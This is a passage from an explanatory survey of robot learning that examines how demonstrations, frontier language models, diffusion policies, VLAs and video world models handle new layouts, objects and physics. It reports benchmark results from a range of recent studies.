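By mid-2026 several systems took a single demonstration as input, including HOST, which uses a video of a person, and Skild AI's S1. Generalist AI's August blog post, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, describes a model whose input holds 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements. Someone records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, often with a pair of handheld grippers, and adds it to this input. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average, and 83% after ten small weight updates on about 50 demonstrations.

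Generalist AI says the model did not practice using examples during training. The company suggests that because everyday physical work is repetitive, a model that learns to predict it may learn to continue a pattern it has just seen. The model can also chain two recordings, unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money, although neither recording includes the movement in between. Generalist AI says that skills learned this way are more brittle than trained ones. It doesn't report how often the model succeeds at the ten tasks without a demonstration, so the 59% doesn't show how much the recording contributed.

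The post also describes something close to our robot's problem with the mug. After five minutes of demonstrations in which a person brushed a block into a bowl, the model used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million training scenes and found none that closely resembled this. The model had switched to the method that suited the tool, but these are single episodes, and in this case its weights had changed.

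General-purpose AI models can now control a robot without any robot training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose where a simulated robot's two hands should go, one move at a time, while ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The team ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark and compared it with 40 policies trained for robots. The table gives success rates for Astra and for DM0.5, the best of the 40.

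| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.5, an earlier model, averaged 0.9% with the same controls. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 1%. It never inserted test tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. Unlike the trained policies, the language models received a written description of each task. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real hardware after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment. Another evaluation, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), paired Astra with the trained policy π0.5, and the combination reached 48% on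 part of RoboDojo.

Astra succeeded less often when Zhang and colleagues gave it one correct solution from a different layout of the same task. Across 34 tasks with ten layouts each, its success rate was 22.9% with no demonstration, 17.9% with pictures and hand positions, and 12.9% with a description in words. With pictures and hand positions, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the harm from this kind of demonstration is uncertain. With the description, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

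Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have carried over hand positions that were right only in the old layout, when it should have mapped them onto the new scene. Alternatively, Astra may already have understood the tasks, and an example did not help with its weak point, precise movement. *VICTR* (2026), a study of examples as input for VLAs, similarly proposes that demonstrations mainly help a model such as π0.5 understand unseen tasks, while Astra can work out what a task requires from the scene and the instruction.

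In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that require memory. On two of these tasks, which involved imitation, it did at least as well as people, while the best trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard did poorly.

A model's own attempts may be more useful to it than somebody else's demonstration. Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1, the agent that tipped over a mustard bottle with a spoon, a memory where it recorded observations, strategies and code after each attempt. Practising each RoboDojo task raised its success rate on new layouts from 26.4% to 84.1%. When it attempted each task only once, in sequence, the rate still reached 57.6%, and what it learned helped on tasks it had not yet tried. The agent has already interpreted the episodes in its notes and drawn lessons from them, so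 it has less mapping to do on a later attempt.

### What a small set of demonstrations leaves behind

A policy trained in the ordinary way stores no episodes, but it may have absorbed them more or less whole. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, a popular type of network that starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step to produce a sequence of movements. Such a network often has over 100 million weights and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. It works well in practice, although by the usual rules of machine learning it should fit those examples too closely and fail on anything else.

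He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup, with a single demonstration at each of 30 evenly spaced positions and a square in the middle left empty. They then put the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests they added objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog. They measured how closely each resulting movement followed a demonstrated one:

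$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the closest demonstration}}{\text{distance between the two closest demonstrations}}$$

A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between two demonstrations. If the policy had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position, a cup halfway between two positions should give a score of about 0.5. The scores were close to 1 throughout. With the cup between four training positions, the robot replayed the movement for one of the four. With the cat or the dog, it still produced a demonstrated movement, usually the same one or two.

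The score doesn't measure whether the robot grasped the cup. Replay can still succeed because the policy takes a new observation after each short sequence and can choose a better match. In the terms used for our robot, the network retrieves but doesn't adapt.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the camera images into a code, and the program finds the most similar stored code and replays the movement that followed. If nothing is similar enough, it flags the scene as unfamiliar and can switch to a safe response. The table matched the diffusion policy on all 30 familiar positions, took 9 milliseconds per decision instead of 2.65 seconds, and needed 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. The diffusion policy replayed the wrong movement in two of seven altered scenes. With its best settings, the table chose correctly in five of the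 seven and flagged the other two as unfamiliar.

The evidence comes from one task and 30 demonstrations, and the table needed careful tuning. He and colleagues expect more data to produce real generalization. In a toy version, a large network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced those points, while the same network trained on 100,000 points learned the whole outline.

### Moving the objects in a familiar test

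Large VLAs have been trained on much more data, and many now score above 95% on LIBERO. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes object positions and instructions, and concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect memorized movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, OpenVLA and π0 scored above 90% on the original tasks but 0% when LIBERO-PRO's objects moved slightly. The newer π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, which tests seven kinds of change, moving the camera or the arm's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

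Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) show in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* why the original test is so easy to pass by replay. In six of the ten tasks in one group, the target object starts in the same place in all 50 test scenes, within a millimetre of its position in the training demonstrations. They moved the object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where another policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, to ensure that the task was still possible.

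| Policy | Original positions | Object moved 4 to 12 cm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA, also trained on LIBERO-Plus | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

These scores are for policies that use a new camera image after every ten movements. By default, π0.5 uses a new image only after every 50, which takes two and a half seconds. With the default setting, it scored 85.7% on the original positions and 40.2% on the moved ones. Some of its apparent memorization therefore came from moving too long without a new image, which may also have lowered its scores in other tests.

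Extra training on a narrow set of demonstrations can greatly weaken an ability the policy already had. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on single tasks, and its success with moved objects dropped in all 21 combinations of task and training method. In one case, it still succeeded every time with the object in its original place, but its success rate with the object moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

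LIBERO-Plus also changed instructions it wasn't meant to reword. In about 85% of its test variants, the software had added the test settings to the end of the instruction, as in "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When Ide and colleagues removed this text, the success rates of the two SmolVLA policies rose by 18 to 52 points, depending on the group of tasks, while those of eight others changed by at most 8. According to the survey, many models largely ignore the instruction in LIBERO-Plus. The two SmolVLA policies did follow it, switching tasks when told to, but they still did much worse when it ended with two irrelevant words.

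AMP1, which uses Google's Gemini 4 Argon to control the arm directly, succeeded in 95.2% of 3,000 attempts on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark with no practice or demonstrations, compared with 34.9% for π0.5. Most of AMP1's failures came from instructions that didn't specify what the benchmark would accept, such as which side of a stove counts as its front.

### Telling an analogy from a task label

A policy that does better with an example than without one may be using it only to identify the task. A recording of somebody ladling beans could work just like the word "scoop". As a stricter test, Huang and colleagues propose changing the demonstration in a way that matters to the task, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the policy's behaviour changes to match. The altered alphabets in the tests of language models served a similar purpose.

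For the beans, a person could record two good demonstrations that differ only in whether the ladle enters the pot from the left or the right. The same instruction would accompany both, without naming the task or the side. To distinguish analogy from copying, the pot must also move between the demonstration and the test. After showing the robot the ladle entering from the left, we could replace that demonstration with another one.

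| How the robot uses the demonstration | Replaced by one of wiping the counter | Replaced by one with entry from the right, pot in its old place | The same replacement, pot moved 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | No change | No change | No change |
| As a task label | Wipes | No change | No change |
| Copies the motion | Wipes | Enters from the right | Goes to the old place and misses |
| As an analogy | Wipes | Enters from the right | Enters the moved pot from the right |

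Each combination needs many attempts, because most policies include some randomness and a single run could change sides by chance.

In at least one case, RICL's results fit the second row better than the last. In all 20 demonstrations with an idli plate, a tray with hollows for steaming rice cakes, the person dipped the gripper into a hollow and moved the plate. The robot instead closed its gripper beside the plate and pushed. It had picked up the goal from the demonstrations, but not the method. RICL also improved much more on the early stages of tasks, such as reaching the right object, than on finishing them. It passed up to 84% of the intermediate checkpoints, compared with 21% for the original model, which often went for the wrong object. A label could explain much of that gain, but not all of it, because RICL also managed some grasps and motions that the original model could not.

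The same kind of test could show why demonstrations hurt Astra's performance. If Astra copied positions from the old layout, its hand should miss toward those positions, and moving the objects in the demonstration by 10 cm should shift its misses in the same direction.

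## Learned predictors outside their training cases

A robot can also test its options in a world model, as it did in a physics simulator. Engineers write the laws of motion into a simulator, but a world model has to learn them from video, along with anything else that happened to be true of those videos.

### Choosing an action with a world model

Suppose the robot is holding the mug and has a picture of the goal, a bowl full of beans. It proposes several movements, such as scoops at different angles. The world model predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A scoring rule compares every prediction with the goal, and the robot carries out the movement with the best score, takes a new picture and starts again. In symbols,

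$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_i \in \{a_1,\dots,a_N\}} d\big(f_\theta(o, a_i),\, g\big)$$

Here $o$ is the current picture, $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the proposed movements, and $f_\theta(o, a_i)$ is the result that the world model, with weights $\theta$, predicts for movement $a_i$. The function $d$ measures how far a prediction is from the goal picture $g$. The robot chooses $a^*$, the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

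*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to push a box across a table. Its world model predicts the list of numbers that an image network would produce from the future picture, rather than the picture itself, and $d$ is the distance between two such lists. The program samples a batch of movements, ranks them, samples a second batch around the best ones, and carries out the resulting average movement.

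This program predicts only one step ahead, which is enough for pushing a box towards a mark but not for the beans, where the robot has to move the mug away from the bowl before filling it. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) handles such cases by predicting further ahead. A vision-language model proposes a movement, and the world model predicts the result as a short video. If the video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, for example, the vision-language model raises the target. The system then predicts the results for a small grid of nearby targets, and the vision-language model picks the best.

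Good candidate movements can make up for imperfect predictions. In simulated tests with objects in new places, World Action Planner considered six movements using learned predictions and succeeded in 82% of attempts. An older method sampled 16 movements and got perfect predictions from the simulator, but succeeded in 50%. On new tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

In principle, a world model should transfer more widely than a policy. A robot can learn something from watching one push that applies to every task involving pushing, while a demonstrated action guides it only in the task being demonstrated. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for simple settings, assuming the physics stays the same from task to task. The advantage disappears if the model has stored particular pushes instead of what they have in common.

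### Balls that copy other balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, asked whether video models learn physical laws or recall similar videos. They used a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling. They trained video networks from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos. Each network received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program measured the balls' speeds in the generated video and compared them with the true ones.

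They tested each network in two ways on these events, and used a third test with more complicated scenes.

| Test | What was new | Result with the most training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | Particular sizes and speeds, within the trained range | Speed error 0.012 for constant motion |
| Outside the training range | Sizes or speeds beyond the trained range | Speed error 0.427 for constant motion |
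| New combinations | Familiar objects that had never appeared together | 10% of videos looked physically wrong |

The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on true videos, so the first result is almost perfect. The second is about 35 times worse. More data and larger networks steadily reduced errors inside the training range but not outside it. Outside that range, a medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Constant speed is about the simplest law of motion, since the ball just keeps moving as it did in the first three frames.

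More training data did help with new combinations of objects. Each scene in this test had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which fell and hit each other. There are 70 possible sets of four. When the training videos covered only six sets, people judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen sets to be physically wrong. This fell to 18% with 30 sets and 10% with 60. The number of training videos grew with the number of sets, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity. But with six sets, people already accepted 97% of the generated videos of familiar sets, which suggests that variety made the difference.

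To see how the networks went wrong, Kang and colleagues trained one on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4), then showed it balls at speeds in between. The balls it generated drifted towards the slow or the fast range. When the gap between the ranges was smaller, the network mostly got the middle speeds right. For collisions, it did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by trained pairs, even when the hole in the training data was large, but badly on pairs outside them.

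The clearest sign of copying came from a network trained only on fast balls. Some training videos were mirrored, so balls moved in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, the network sometimes made it reverse after the first frames, which violates the laws of motion. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the network continuing a mirrored video, the closest match it had for a slow ball. Networks trained without mirrored videos never reversed a ball, although they did speed it up.

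They also worked out which similarities count most in this matching. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the square immediately turned into a ball, which means the network matched it by colour and took the shape from the matching videos. Similar tests with other pairs of features gave the order colour, size, speed, shape, from most to least important. Some results were close. When size was tested against speed, the network usually kept both as they were and shifted only at extreme values.

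This order suits robots poorly, because they usually need shape far more than colour. The behaviour resembles retrieval without adaptation, as in the diffusion policy that replayed stored movements, except that here the network changed the new scene to fit the old one. A program like SME would have kept the present ball's speed and carried over only the relation that speed stays constant.

According to the project page for Kang and colleagues' *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, adding the balls' initial states to the input as numbers made errors outside the training range slightly larger, and adding them as text made the errors much larger.

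The study is good evidence that networks of this kind, trained from scratch on a few physical quantities, don't extrapolate, however many similar videos they train on. It is weaker evidence about a model first trained on a large share of the world's video, because that training covers many more kinds of motion, and a speed missing from one dataset may be common in others.

### Real scenes and rewards for correct motion

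Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested commercial and research models on Physics-IQ, their benchmark of 66 real scenes, each filmed twice from three angles. One scene shows a line of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and another shows a kettlebell dropped on a pillow. A model receives up to three seconds of video, or a single frame if it accepts only that, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels.

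A score of 100% represents the agreement between two real takes of the same scene, which differ slightly because of chance. The best of eight model versions scored 29.5%, and models that produced more realistic-looking video did not do better on physics.

The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the score is weak evidence about today's models. The scoring is also strict about position and timing, and a model given only one frame can't determine how fast things are moving. Physics-IQ tests unseen conditions only if its odd scenes are absent from the models' training videos. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it because the companies don't publish those videos.

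Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) used unexpected events for the same purpose in *Dreaming in Distribution*. They collected 1,487 clips of accidents and cooking mistakes, marked the moment at which each became unavoidable, and gave video models only the footage before that moment. The models tended to turn the scene back into a routine one, so that a person about to fall might carry on as normal. The videos came closer to what really happened when a language model was shown the same footage and described the coming accident in the prompt. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, since routine actions are far more common in training videos than accidents. A robot's world model may therefore be least reliable about the failures the robot most needs to foresee.

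Kang and colleagues' networks could combine simple events, but combining physical laws also remains hard for video models in more realistic scenes. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current video models did worse when the result of one law, such as the speed after a fall, was the starting point for another. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

One response is to train the laws in. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, take a finished video model and train it further with a reward for correct motion. A second program estimates how far each pixel moves between frames, which stands in for speed. If $\phi_t$ is this movement at frame $t$, an object under constant force should satisfy

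$$\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \approx 0$$

Le and colleagues reward a video model when an object's speed changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. An object that vanishes would also satisfy this, because it doesn't move, so they add a second reward that compares the look of the generated video with a simulated one. They trained on 50,000 simulated videos of things falling, flying and sliding on ramps. Half of their 10,000 test videos used conditions outside the training range, and they report gains there too, for new heights, speeds and amounts of friction.

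But this can't show that the model discovered a law from video, because the reward already contains the law. The equation also holds for any constant acceleration, so it doesn't distinguish a ball falling on Earth from one falling on the Moon, and it fails at the instant something hits the floor.

Another option is to build the extrapolation into the network's design. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a video model in which the network predicts only the third-order and higher changes in its description of the scene, and ordinary numerical integration supplies the rest. On five simple physics tasks, it extrapolated far better than a standard video network like Kang and colleagues'. Much of that success probably comes from the integration, because a ball at constant speed or in free fall has no third-order changes in position, which leaves the network little to get wrong.

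### A shaken lamp

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found a case where pretrained video models went beyond their training examples without such help. They made simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, and trained six large video models on 5,206 of them using the standard objective for generating video, with nothing about physics added. Each model was then given a picture of a lamp and the movement of the ceiling, and had to generate the next 12 seconds.

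Most of this motion is a small, regular swing, which a model could imitate without having the law. The researchers therefore tested three parts of the law separately:

- The lamp should swing most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. All six models reproduced this.
- The lamp should rise at both ends of its swing, since its rod has a fixed length. Five models did this accurately.
- Large swings should take longer than small ones. Five models reproduced this when they first saw two seconds of real swinging.

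The third is the hardest test. For a pendulum that swings out to an angle $\theta_0$, in radians, the time for one swing is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \dots\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the time for a tiny swing. A swing to 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than a swing to 10 degrees. The effect accounts for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, and only about 1% of the two-second training clips had swings beyond 45 degrees.

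To check whether the models were just copying the rhythm of the two-second clip, the researchers replaced it with a clip of an imaginary pendulum that takes the same time for every swing, large or small. Both clips ended in the same picture. The models still slowed down for large swings, almost as much as before.

Lamp length allows a more direct comparison with Kang and colleagues' results. Effective lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training and from 0.70 to 1.76 metres in testing. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would get the length wrong by 14% to 17%. Wan, the most accurate of the six models, had a typical error of at most 6.3%, and the length implied by its motion was always on the correct side of the training range. It also made the lamp in a photograph of a real room swing at about the right rate, and it handled two or three lamps of different lengths under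 one ceiling, though every training video showed a single lamp.

Pretraining seems to have made this extrapolation possible. Two networks trained only on the lamp videos made about half as many errors as Wan on ordinary test cases, but they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Given three lamps, the two networks merged them into one in the middle. Kang and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

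None of the six models could produce a normal swing before the extra training, so pretraining on a great deal of video was not enough by itself. The new lengths were only slightly outside the training range. Five of the six models couldn't manage the large swings from a single picture, which doesn't show whether the lamp is already moving. In one model's video, a lamp released from 60 degrees stayed hanging at an angle. When the researchers trained Wan on a block that rocks and hits the floor, the block lost only about a third as much speed at each impact as it should have. Although impacts occupy few frames, this error matters for robots because their work consists largely of contacts.

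### Asking for different gravity

The lamp's length is visible in the picture. Gravity and friction usually aren't, so a model has to learn them from the motion or from a description. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested learning from a description in *PhysResponse*, another November paper. They simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a book sliding into a can, under different values of gravity, friction and starting speed. They gave ten video models the first picture and a prompt that stated the values, then reran the simulation with many values to find which one best explained each generated video.

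| Quantity | Error on correct videos | Lowest error among the ten models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 3.6% | 73.5% | 140.3% |
| Friction | 1.4% | 68.7% | 166.0% |
| Starting speed | 1.1% | 53.5% | 93.4% |

For most models, the gravity in the video was almost unrelated to the gravity in the prompt. When asked for a scene on the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², the most accurate model produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², which is higher than Earth's gravity. Some of the large errors come from videos in which hardly anything moves. The usual measures of picture quality don't detect these errors. Repeating the first frame scored better than all ten models on three of these measures, so a robot that scores predictions by how much they look like the goal may misjudge them.

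The researchers also used 51 pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips the can onto a shelf and a slower one doesn't. When the prompts described what should happen, the best model got both scenes right in 42.1% of the cases that could be judged. Without such descriptions, no model exceeded 12%.

Training on 16 of the 20 kinds of interaction also improved one model's physics on the other four. Its gravity error on those four fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The four new kinds used familiar objects and values, so this test is like Kang and colleagues' test with new combinations and doesn't show how the model would handle a gravity it had never seen. Better physics didn't reliably produce better outcomes. When the prompts were detailed, one version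 of the trained model got fewer pairs right than it had before training.

In both November studies, the models made little use of numbers in their input. When the lamp researchers gave Wan a wrong length, the lamp still swung at the rate the picture implied. Ignoring the number is sensible for length, which the picture shows, but not for friction.

### When a robot meets a changed world

A robot's world model may face new places, new objects or new physics, and new places are the easiest. In World Action Planner's tests, the world model had seen only the original layouts, but the system still did much better than policies when the objects were in new positions. The table also includes the fairest comparison, the same vision-language planner acting without predicted videos.

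| Success rate | Trained policy π0.5 | Planner without world model | Planner with world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new places | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Before the last test, of 40 attempts, the world model trained on ten failed attempts to put a green can into a basket. It could then predict successful attempts, which it had never seen. A policy can learn little from imitating failures, but a world model learns from them what happens when a can hits the rim. The physics didn't change between training and test, though, so the results show that a world model can apply what it has learned in a new arrangement.

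New sizes are harder, at least when they are far from the training size. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a robot that learned to line up a wrench with a nut of one size, using a learned world model in simulation. The real robot succeeded in 74.2% of 31 attempts with that size, 80% of 15 with a somewhat different size, and 33.3% of 15 with the size furthest from the training size. With so few attempts, the true rate for that last size could be between about 15% and 58%.

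Suliga and colleagues changed only the physics of a task in which a robot had to push a box 8 cm forward without turning it much. In one test, they put a weight inside the right side of the box, which looked the same from outside. In the other, they laid a cloth under half of the track, so one side of the box dragged.

| Success on the real robot, 30 attempts each | Normal box | Hidden weight | Cloth under one side |
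|---|---|---|---|
| World model as trained | 86.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| After three practice episodes | – | 90.0% | 100% |

A model that worked well on the normal box failed almost every time after a change that a person would correct for within a push or two. In simulation, a diffusion policy's success rate also dropped to 0% with the hidden weight.

After the robot pushes the box, the program compares the world model's prediction with the camera images. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small added layers, about 4.5% of the size of the predictor, to cancel the difference. Some of these layers work inside the predictor and others correct its output. The program used only 24 frames from three episodes and needed neither a reward nor a measurement of the hidden weight. Retraining the whole predictor on the same frames worked as well with the cloth, but reached only 20% with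 the hidden weight.

The correction is specific to the weighted box. A correction trained on the normal box reduced the prediction error from the side camera almost as much, but in simulation with the hidden weight it gave 6% success, compared with 72% for the one trained on the weighted box. Most of the prediction error evidently had nothing to do with the weight, but the small remainder determined whether the box turned. Learning the weighted box also reduced the model's success on the normal one from 85.3% to 54%. A correction learned in simulation gave 0% success on the real robot.

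The method is also slow, taking about 28 seconds per movement, and the evidence covers one task and two changes. *MetaPusher* (2026) gives similar evidence from more varied cases. It trains a model of pushing on many simulated objects so that the model can adapt quickly, then updates both the model and the plan after each real push. It needed no practice beforehand and had a 100% success rate in real-world tests with objects it had not seen.

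Suliga and colleagues leave open how a robot could keep and reuse several corrections. The robot could store each correction with the episode in which it learned it, but it couldn't find the right one by appearance, because a box with a hidden weight looks like any other. It would have to push the box first, then search its memory for an episode in which a box turned the same way.
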